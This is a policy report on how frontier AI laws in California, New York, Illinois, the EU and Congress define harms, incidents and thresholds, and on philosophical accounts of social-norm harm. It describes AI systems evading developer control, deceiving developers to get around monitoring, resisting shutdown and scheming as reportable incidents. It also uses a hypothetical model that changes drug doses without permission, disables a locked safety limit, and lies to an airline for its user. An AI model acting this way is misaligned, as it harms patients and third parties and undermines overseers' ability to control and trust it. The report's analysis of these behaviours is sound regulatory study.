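# Defining and regulating social-norm and safety harms from frontier AI

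## What is a harm-based trigger?

The European Union and three American states now have laws that put extra duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. These are general-purpose systems that can write, program and reason across many subjects, at or near the highest capability of their time. The group changes every few months. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, counted seven in May 2026, each from a different company.

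A law regulating frontier AI needs a trigger, the condition that decides whom the law binds and when. Once the trigger is met, a developer may have to report to a regulator or submit to an audit. Other laws ban a practice, suspend a product or make a company liable for damages. A harm-based trigger is met when a harm has occurred or threatens to occur. Most frontier AI laws depend first on the size of the model instead, and much of the debate about them is over whether size is a good proxy for danger.

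Triggers are common in law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, describes a threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value. For example, the Federal Reserve more closely supervises American banks with $250 billion or more in assets. Harm is harder to put in that form because someone has to recognise it, describe it and connect it with a cause, whereas a bank's assets are already a number in its accounts.

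### Four things a trigger can depend on

A legislature can tie a trigger to training compute, tested capability, an observable event or harm. The example of a hypothetical model called Larch shows how far apart in time these triggers can be met.

In January, Larch's developer budgets 2 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) for the training run. FLOP are the usual unit of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while a model learns. According to Sexton, the California and New York laws start at 10^26 FLOP and the EU's at 10^25, so the company knows before training begins that its model will cross all three thresholds.

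In August, training ends and testers find that Larch can guide a person with no scientific background through making a dangerous pathogen. A capability trigger now applies, and a law might delay release until safeguards are in place. So far, companies have mostly set such thresholds themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as developers whose frameworks tighten controls when a model crosses a capability threshold, while regulators have used compute as a proxy for capability.

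By November, Larch is on sale and a hospital is using it to manage pharmacy software. Larch changes the maximum dose of a heart drug without permission. A nurse notices the odd figure, and no patient receives the wrong dose. If the law lists unauthorised changes to medical systems as reportable events, the company must report the change now, even though no one has been hurt.

In February the same fault appears at a second hospital and a patient dies. A trigger that requires actual harm applies only then, thirteen months after the compute trigger. A trigger that also covers threatened harm could have applied in November if a regulator had concluded that the fault would probably recur.

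A harm-based trigger is met only after harm occurs, and this delay limits what a law can require. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that a developer can hardly adopt particular practices for its training data if it learns only after deployment that the law covers it. A harm-based trigger therefore suits liability, but a duty to test before release needs a trigger that can be met before release.

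### Hazard, risk, incident, near miss and harm

The Larch example also illustrates five terms that people often use loosely. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as Larch's ability to change dose limits. Risk also accounts for how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The November event was a near miss, meaning it could have caused serious harm but did not. The February event was an incident, and the harm was the death, not the software fault that led to it.

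Official vocabularies cut the ground a little differently. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, starts from the division between actual and potential harm. In the wording that the research blog beSpacific reproduces, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four harms:

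- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD calls potential dangers "AI hazards". By its definitions, November's near miss is a hazard and only February's death is an incident. Under a duty to report "incidents" in the OECD's sense, the regulator would not have learned of the near miss at the first hospital. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats how far a risk must have materialised as one of seven basic choices in designing a reporting system. These choices take time. According to *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's experts and officials deliberated over their definitions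 for more than 18 months.

### Broken norms, injured bodies and the cases between

A social norm is a shared expectation about how people ought to behave, enforced by approval and disapproval as well as by law. Social-norm harm is the injury or wrong caused when an AI system breaks such a norm or helps someone break it. For example, a student might use an image generator to make a sexual picture of a classmate without her consent, or a fraudster might clone a woman's voice and persuade her father to send money. Nobody touches either victim, and the classmate may never learn that the picture exists, but most people would still say the student wronged her.

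Physical-safety harm means death, bodily injury, or damage that directly endangers life or health. Examples include a patient receiving the wrong dose and a town losing its clean water because an attacker used a model to break into the treatment plant's controls. People seldom dispute that these are harms, but they do dispute what caused them or how likely they were.

Psychological harm, meaning injury to mental health or functioning rather than offence or discomfort, is partly a safety harm and partly a social-norm harm. Suppose a chatbot persuades a lonely man, over several months, that his family is plotting against him, until he stops sleeping and loses his job. His condition is an injury that a doctor can diagnose and that may lead to bodily harm. But it came about through conversations that breached norms about honesty and about exploiting vulnerable people. There is also no clear point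 at which distress becomes injury. A law limited to bodily injury could exclude this man's case, while a law against deception might cover the chatbot's conduct without taking his injury into account.

### Defining the frontier

The idea of defining frontier models by the harm they could do is older than the statutes. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined them as highly capable foundation models (models with broad training data that developers can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose this wording to keep regulation clearly connected to its purpose. They acknowledged that someone would have to judge how likely a model is to have dangerous capabilities before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. At the time, they knew of no rigorous way to do that for a model still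 being planned. Some of them preferred to cover any development that goes beyond existing systems, for instance by using more training compute than models already in use.

A compute threshold offered a way around this problem. In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which they estimated would cost roughly $100 million. Training compute is a simple, objective measure that a developer can calculate in advance, and a company that can afford that much computing can probably afford to comply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the same case from the industry's side, arguing that the burden falls on very few companies because only a few can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

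Anderljung and colleagues expected a fixed compute threshold to become outdated. Better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations, so models below the threshold become more likely to be dangerous over time. The researchers suggested lowering the threshold by a formula, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation.

Other changes have since weakened the link between training compute and danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better the longer it computes on a question, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed that month. The computing a model does to answer a question is called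 inference, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing compute regime attaches its duties to training and none to inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can also stay below a threshold through distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, or fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. What counts as training compute is also debatable. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed runs or the computing that produces synthetic training data.

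American export law had this problem in the 1990s, when it defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit became obsolete, and according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* the controls were ineffective at best for several years.

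Writers on this question in 2026 broadly agree that compute is a poor measure of danger, but they disagree about the remedy. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, sees no strong technical basis for the current thresholds. She cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, far more than the handful legislators had in mind. She wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, write a definition based on relevant capabilities and keep it current. Sexton also favours a definition that changes as capabilities do, though he finds compute workable for now. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn (2026), in *Beyond FLOPs*, agree that compute thresholds catch harmless models and miss risky ones, but they insist on bright-line rules because a qualitative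 test with several parts would leave developers unsure whether the law covers them. California's technology department must reassess the state's definition by 1 January 2027.

Capability definitions would not go out of date in the same way, but they would bring back the difficulty of 2023, since somebody has to run the tests and agree on what they show. General benchmarks may not be enough, because some systems might be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on tests of general ability (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if a dangerous property brings a model under the law, its developer has a reason not to look for that property. They would have the law cover companies instead, for example any that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI.

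### The case for harm triggers and the case against

A harm-based trigger depends on the harms people want to prevent, such as a death or a faked sexual picture, rather than on proxies for them. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that definitions with such layers easily lose touch with their purpose. A harm-based trigger works the same way however cheap training becomes. If Larch's developer distils it into a model that runs on a laptop, far below any compute threshold, the trigger still applies when the small model misdoses a patient. Regulators also don't need to foresee every danger. The California report expects that a duty to report damage to life, property or finances would alert officials to threats nobody had thought to list.

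A model's size matters least for violations of social norms. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reports scholars' view that misinformation, bias, privacy violations and content that inspires physical harm occur in general-purpose models regardless of computing power. This supports harm-based triggers, but it also counts against putting them in a law that covers only frontier models, because that law would miss other systems that cause the same harms. Maldonado accepts this gap and would reserve frontier statutes for exceptional dangers such as mass casualties, leaving discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data to laws on how people use AI.

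The most obvious objection to a harm-based trigger is that it takes effect only after harm has occurred. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate only models whose harms would be too serious for remedies after the event to suffice. If someone had used Larch to make and release a pathogen, a trigger that required deaths would have been nearly useless. It would have done some good in the case of the dosing fault, because a suspension after one death could have protected patients elsewhere.

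Harm is also hard to define. Several people who commented on the California working group's draft objected that it lacked precise definitions of terms such as "harm" and "incident". The final report recommends starting with a narrow, clearly defined set of harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields have sometimes made useful reports hard to find among irrelevant ones. But a narrow list leaves out harms its drafters did not think of. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) describes the same tradeoff in regulation generally. Specific rules give developers certainty but go out of date, while broad principles adapt but cost more to enforce. The wording of a harm trigger may therefore become outdated, even if the trigger avoids the similar problem with compute figures.

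A harm-based trigger also depends on somebody reporting the harm. The California report notes evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that capability triggers will tempt developers not to look, and harm-based triggers create the same temptation when the proof that a model caused an injury is in the developer's own logs.

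Legislators can reduce the delay by including threatened harm in the trigger. A regulator could then have stopped Larch's use in pharmacies in November, after the nurse's discovery. It would first have had to decide how likely the fault was to recur and how many people it might hurt, the kind of advance judgement that compute thresholds were meant to avoid. Combining this trigger with a compute threshold would make that decision easier. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a compute threshold as a filter that prompts further scrutiny. Such a law would have required Larch's developer, because of the model's size, to watch for faults and record them from the first day of use, and the regulator would have had that record when it made its decision in November.

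## Which physical harms do frontier AI laws count?

In California, New York and Illinois, developers whose models exceed a compute threshold must plan for some physical harms and report others. The three states' definitions are nearly the same and center on disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The EU has no such minimum, and one serious injury can be enough. Several bills in Congress would set a national rule, and two use California's figures.

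### Catastrophic risk in California

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and the other two states used it as a model. Its main term is "catastrophic risk", which section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code defines. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online database of AI laws, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

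- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm is the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
- The harm arises from a single incident in which the model does something on the law's list.

The list covers three things a model might do. It might give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might evade the control of its developer or user. Or it might act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

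Damage to property counts under this definition, though secondary accounts disagree about whether it does. Property can be intangible, so the destruction of valuable data might qualify, but a fall in a company's share price would not, because section 22757.16 excludes lost equity value. The casualty threshold is 51 people, and it covers serious injuries as well as deaths, though summaries tend to misstate it as "50+ deaths". The wording seems to count deaths and serious injuries together, so an incident that killed 20 people and seriously injured 31 would probably qualify. The section does not define "serious injury".

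The clause about crimes uses terms from criminal law, such as murder and theft, that courts have interpreted for centuries, unlike most terms in AI legislation. But these crimes depend on a state of mind as well as an act. Murder in California is an unlawful killing with malice, which means roughly an intent to kill or a conscious disregard for life. A court applying the clause would have to imagine a human doing what the model did, with no guidance from the definition on what that person intended. A careless human who kills someone is usually guilty of manslaughter at most, which is not on the list. A model that kills by mistake might therefore fall outside the clause however many people die, unless it had also evaded someone's control.

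The requirement that the model act without meaningful human oversight leaves out other cases. If an attacker directs a model step by step to break into a town's water treatment plant, the model is not acting without oversight, and California's weapons clause does not mention cyberweapons. The same attack could meet the definition if the attacker gave the model a target and left it to work alone.

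SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that people can find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model. It excludes harm from a combination of the model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 imposes duties to address catastrophic risks before anyone is harmed. A "large" frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for assessing and reducing these risks, and must summarise its assessments when it releases a new frontier model. The law does not give any official the power to stop the release.

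The duty to report depends on a separate term, "critical safety incident", which covers four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

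The figures of 50 people and $1 billion therefore matter less for reporting than summaries of the law suggest. A developer must report a theft of model weights or a loss of control if it injures one person, and must report deception by a model even if nobody is injured. SB 53 does not define loss of control, so a regulator could call Larch's fatal dosing error a loss of control while the developer calls it a software fault. The near miss at the first hospital would not be reportable either way, because it injured nobody.

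Writers who disagree about whether SB 53 counts property damage may have read different parts of the law, which defines "critical safety incident" twice. Under section 22757.11, a theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* shows that the second definition, which SB 53 added to the state's Labor Code along with whistleblower protections, also covers a theft of weights that leads to damage to or loss of property. This second definition helps determine which employees the law protects, since they must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents.

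A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These duties apply to every frontier developer, but the civil penalty of up to $1 million applies only to large ones.

The Department of Technology's annual review covers the definitions of frontier models and their developers but not the harm thresholds, which will stay at 50 people and $1 billion until the legislature changes them.

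### New York and Illinois

Many summaries of New York's RAISE Act are out of date because the legislature rewrote the law after first passing it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), for example, gives a threshold of 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage and contrasts it with California's threshold of 50 deaths. An earlier version of California's SB 53, analysed by a California Assembly committee, also used the higher number, covering risks of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

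New York's amending bill replaced the original text. The Assembly version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the figures of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion, and lists the same four critical safety incidents almost word for word. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the amendment also adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate.

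New York will give developers less time to report an incident. They must do so within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition keeps a company from gaining time by delaying its formal conclusion. The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The developer may still argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

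Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The definition of catastrophic risk in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* opens like California's and uses the same figure of more than 50 people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of both earlier laws but adds a mandatory independent audit. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

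### The EU's four outcomes

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act takes another approach. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
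- serious harm to property or the environment

Much depends on the word "serious", because the article sets no minimum number of victims or sum of money. It also does not specify how a system must cause the harm, so it makes no difference whether the system evaded control, helped to build a weapon or made a mistake.

In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on what counts as "serious" harm to health. The draft borrows from the EU's rules on medical devices and includes life-threatening illness or injury, impairment of a body part or function, and conditions that cause or prolong a hospital stay. A broken leg that needs surgery would probably qualify, but a bruise would not. The Commission issued the draft for consultation, so its details could change, and even the final guidance would not bind the courts.

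Two reporting duties depend on the definition of a serious incident. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that control the safety of a gas or water supply, to report serious incidents. They generally have up to 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

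The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 73's reporting duty binds only providers of high-risk systems, so in practice the Omnibus postpones it too. Article 55's reporting duty does not depend on the high-risk rules, so the delay does not exempt frontier developers from it.

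### The federal proposals

Three federal proposals would override at least some of the state laws. Congress had enacted none of them by mid-October 2026 and was out of session until after the November midterm elections, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July, keeps California's figures but adds cyberweapons to the list of weapons a model might help someone develop or release. That addition could cover the attacker who directs a model step by step. The Act also treats unauthorised access to weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents, even when nobody is injured. If Larch's unauthorised change to the dose limit counted as a loss of control, Larch's developer would have had to report the near miss.

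The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary would have to make a new finding to renew a final order. Licensed outside organisations would continually assess whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate. Safeguards would count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model could be allowed to carry more risk.

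In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to committee on the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined AI bill ready for a floor vote in December.

The draft AEGIS Act comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Politico reported on 16 October that the company was showing it to lawmakers. According to CNA, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Press accounts of the draft do not mention the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons that California and the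 FRONTIER Act include.

Under AEGIS, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other federal agency could halt the model's development, deployment or internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described AEGIS as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

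Senators from both parties have been working on a third proposal. The negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Commerce Secretary could request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week, but they were still debating the duty of care on 15 September.

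### One accident under each definition

Suppose Larch also controls the pressure in a city's gas network and sends too much gas into old pipes. The resulting explosions kill nobody, but they seriously injure 40 people and cause $900 million in damage. The number of injured people is 11 short of the American threshold, and the damage is also below the threshold for damage. The laws do not add injuries and damage together, so being close to both thresholds makes no difference.

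Whether the harm counts also depends on what Larch did. It might have relied on a broken sensor while doing only what its operators had authorised, or it might have disabled a pressure limit that they had locked. The table applies each definition to both versions and, for the EU, assumes that the city is in a member state.

| Law or proposal | Larch trusts a broken sensor | Larch disables the locked limit |
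|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: harm figures for catastrophic risk | Not met | Not met |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: incident report | No, because no listed incident fits | Yes, if this is a loss of control, because people suffered bodily injury |
| Illinois SB 315: incident report | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | Yes: serious harm to health and to property | Yes, for the same reasons |
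| FRONTIER Act: incident report | No, because no listed incident fits | Yes, if this is a loss of control, even without the injuries |
| FRONTIER Act: suspension by the Commerce Secretary | No, because the cause is not on the list | Only if a larger accident is now imminent |
| Draft AEGIS Act: suspension by a judge | No, because the cause is not on the list | Only if a larger accident is now imminent and the judge agrees |
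| Senate draft: duty of care | Depends on whether the developer took reasonable steps | Depends on whether the developer took reasonable steps |

Under the American laws, the cause of an accident matters more than its size. If Larch had relied on the sensor and injured 400 people, the developer would still have a good argument that it had nothing to report, because an unintentional error is neither a listed crime nor an escape from control.

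The entry "not met" is also open to dispute, because the wording of SB 53 allows two readings. Catastrophic risk concerns what could foreseeably happen, and the explosions might have injured 100 people if they had occurred at midday near a full school. If Larch had disabled the lock, a regulator could argue that a catastrophic risk had existed and had partly materialised, although only 40 people were hurt. The developer would answer that such a risk materialises only when the harm passes the threshold.

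### The dispute over the figures

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, has criticised the AEGIS draft. Anthropic replies that the figures come from California law and that the bill would leave other liability intact.

AEGIS uses the same figures as California's SB 53, but for a different purpose. In SB 53 they determine which risks a developer must assess and write about, and a company that plans for a disaster of that size loses little if it never happens. In AEGIS they limit when the government may stop a model. A threshold that is reasonable for a planning duty may be too high for an emergency power, because officials who foresee 40 serious injuries would have to let the model keep running. Anthropic could fairly answer that SB 53 contains no power to stop a model, so AEGIS would add one. But AEGIS would also take options away from other federal agencies.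 That restriction matters to Anthropic because, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* notes, the government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

Anthropic's point about liability is relevant to the 40 injured people, who could still sue. The prospect of paying them may also make a developer more careful. But a lawsuit usually comes after the explosion, and a power to block a model is meant to be used before it.

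Encode AI also signed a letter to Senate leaders in September, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026). The signatories want the government to set binding safety standards and leave states free to add their own rules. AEGIS would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, so it conflicts with the letter regardless of the casualty figure it uses.

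Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal, AEGIS, "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. Both bills use the same harm figures, so those cannot explain the difference. AEGIS has a shorter list of causes and requires a judge's order, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first and defend the decision afterwards.

### High, low or graduated thresholds

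High numerical thresholds have advantages. After an accident, a company's lawyers can count the injured, but they may have to guess whether a regulator will consider an injury "serious". A high threshold also spares officials from handling many reports of minor incidents. The case for a high threshold is strongest for suspending a model, because a suspension would cut off every hospital and business that relies on it. A low threshold would also make it easier for officials to shut down a company they disliked.

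Much of that clarity disappears when officials have to act before the harm occurs. They must rely on forecasts, and it is hard to predict whether a fault would injure 40 people or 60. The definitions also set no minimum probability beyond requiring the risk to be "material". Suppose engineers are almost certain that a fault in Larch will injure 40 people. The expected number of injuries is about 40, but the risk is not catastrophic. A different fault has a 1% chance of injuring 60 people, so the expected number is 0.6. That risk could count as catastrophic if a regulator decided that 1% was material and the cause was on the list.

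Past incidents offer little help in choosing a threshold, because they can't show how well a threshold works if no incident has ever met it. Baker Botts observes that the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion, although they included AI agents that escaped their developers' control. Supporters of high thresholds can say that the government should keep its strongest power for something worse, while critics can say that a threshold is too high if nobody could have used that power in such a year.

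Other bills list kinds of events instead of using casualty figures. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report a model that resists shutdown, a theft of model weights, or a capability that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. A regulator could learn of these events before anyone is hurt.

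Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went further in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reports that the bill's "adverse AI incidents" include scheming behaviour and a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition or healthy labour markets. That definition covers much more than physical harm, but "significant" and "healthy" are harder to apply than a count of injured people. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI legislation in September.

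A graduated law would use a different threshold for each response. Reporting burdens a developer much less than a suspension does, so it makes sense to require a report after one serious injury, or after a loss of control that injured nobody. The FRONTIER Act does this in part by separating incidents that developers must report from risks that justify an emergency order. The government would have fewer powers to address risks that fall between the two. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, supports the bill but wants officials to have the power to make companies close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

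In the gas explosion case, a regulator with such a tool could respond to the 40 serious injuries by ordering the city to disconnect Larch from its gas valves until the developer had found and fixed the fault. That order would need much less justification than a national suspension, because every other user could keep using the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could restrict a model in this way only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, the same finding that a full suspension requires.

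## When does breaking a social norm become a harm the law should act on?

After the gas explosion, people could dispute how many injuries the law should require before it acts, but not whether a serious burn is an injury. When a social norm is broken, they can also dispute whether the breach counts as a harm at all, because most breaches are too trivial for any law. Mourners may glare at a man who answers his phone at a funeral, but they don't expect the law to punish him. Legislators who want to treat some of an AI system's breaches as harms need a reason for choosing those and leaving the others to public disapproval.

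### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, defines a social norm by what people believe about each other. A rule is a social norm in a group if its members meet three conditions:

- They believe that enough of the others follow the rule (empirical expectations).
- They believe that enough of the others think they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't (normative expectations).
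- They prefer to follow the rule as long as they hold both beliefs (conditional preference).

Suppose the accountants in a town use the model Larch to draft letters to clients, and each adds a note saying so. One of them, Ruth, would rather leave the note out because she thinks it makes her look lazy. She includes it because the others do and because she expects them to think less of her if she stops. If she heard that half of them had dropped the note, she would probably drop it too, even though her views on honesty hadn't changed.

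A convention, such as where to put the date on a letter, needs only the empirical expectation. People follow a moral norm whatever others do. Bicchieri thinks the line between social and moral norms is debatable, but she usefully suggests asking whether "everyone else does it" is a reasonable excuse. That excuse is reasonable for Ruth but not for a student who makes a sexual picture of a classmate.

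Larch doesn't need beliefs to break a norm, because the norm consists of what people expect. If Larch deleted Ruth's note without telling her, Ruth's clients would have much the same complaint as if Ruth had deleted it herself.

This account also explains why breaking a norm is not always a harm. One of Bicchieri's main examples is honour killing, in which relatives murder a woman because they believe she has shamed the family, and the community ostracises families that refuse. If Larch helped a woman in danger find a shelter, it would help her break her community's norm. Some norms survive even though most of the people who follow them dislike them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a survey in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would be.

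### Content, treatment of users and conduct towards others

An AI system can break a norm through the content it produces, the way it treats its user, or what it does to other people while carrying out a task. The classmate's picture is an example of the first. A user normally requests such content, so the developer is not the only one to blame, and the victim may never have used the system.

Larch might also insult its user, or flatter him into a bad decision, without being asked to. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that chatbots should follow the norms people apply to their own conversations, including cooperation, civility and honesty. His examples of toxic behaviour include stubbornly disputing facts and agreeing uncritically with the user.

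A system is more likely to breach social norms in its dealings with people other than its user when it works as an agent, sending messages or making purchases on someone's behalf. If a user asks Larch to get a refund for a missed flight, Larch might tell the airline that the user's mother has died. The user wanted the refund but may not have wanted the lie. A user who dislikes Larch's manners can stop using it, but the airline's clerk and the classmate never chose to deal with it.

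### Mill and Feinberg on harm and offence

Most arguments about which wrongs the law should punish start from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may coerce an adult only "to prevent harm to others". He did not consider the person's own good, or other people's opinion that he is behaving badly, a sufficient reason.

Mill counted more than bodily injury and lost money as harm. His list of acts injurious to others includes "falsehood or duplicity in dealing with them" and taking unfair advantage of them. He thought such acts deserved moral blame, and punishment in grave cases. In his view, liberty no longer protected conduct once it created definite damage, or a definite risk of damage, to an individual or the public. He treated offence differently, writing that a man's attachment to his own opinion and another man's annoyance at it are no more comparable than an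 owner's wish to keep his purse and a thief's wish to take it.

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, defined harm more exactly in the 1980s. He counted something as a harm only if it both sets back a person's interests and wrongs that person (Cohen 2018, *Harm*). Losing a job to a better candidate sets back your interests but doesn't wrong you. Feinberg's own example is someone so frail that a sneeze could knock him over. The fall would set back his interests, but he couldn't demand that the government stop other people from sneezing.

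Feinberg found that harm alone could not justify some laws that most people accept, such as the ban on public nudity. In *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* he therefore defended a separate offence principle, under which preventing shock, disgust or revulsion is always a relevant reason for a prohibition. It is a weaker reason than preventing harm, and Feinberg restricted it heavily. His earlier *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* requires that almost anyone chosen at random from the whole nation would be likely to find the conduct offensive, and that people can't avoid it without unreasonable effort. A naked man on a bus meets the second condition because passengers can't easily get away from him, while an obscene book fails it because a reader can close it. Pomona College's *Feinberg on Offense* lists further limits, including that the offence must be serious and violate someone's rights.

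### Devlin and Hart on shared morality

The English judge Patrick Devlin would have let the law go further and punish some acts that have no individual victim. In passages from *The Enforcement of Morals* (1965) that Feinberg quotes and discusses, Devlin argues that shared moral beliefs are "invisible bonds" holding a society together. He concludes that a society may use the law to protect its morality from acts that weaken these bonds, just as it protects its government against subversion.

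The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart agreed that a society needs some shared morality, but not that it needs exactly the one it has now, because a society can survive a change in its moral beliefs. Devlin answered that the law should protect the new morality once it has replaced the old one, and that until then reformers could prove their sincerity by breaking the law and accepting the penalty. Feinberg saw another weakness in Devlin's comparison of immorality with subversion. A country's constitution sets out how people may change its laws, so we can tell when someone is trying to change them illegitimately, but there is no such procedure for changing morality.

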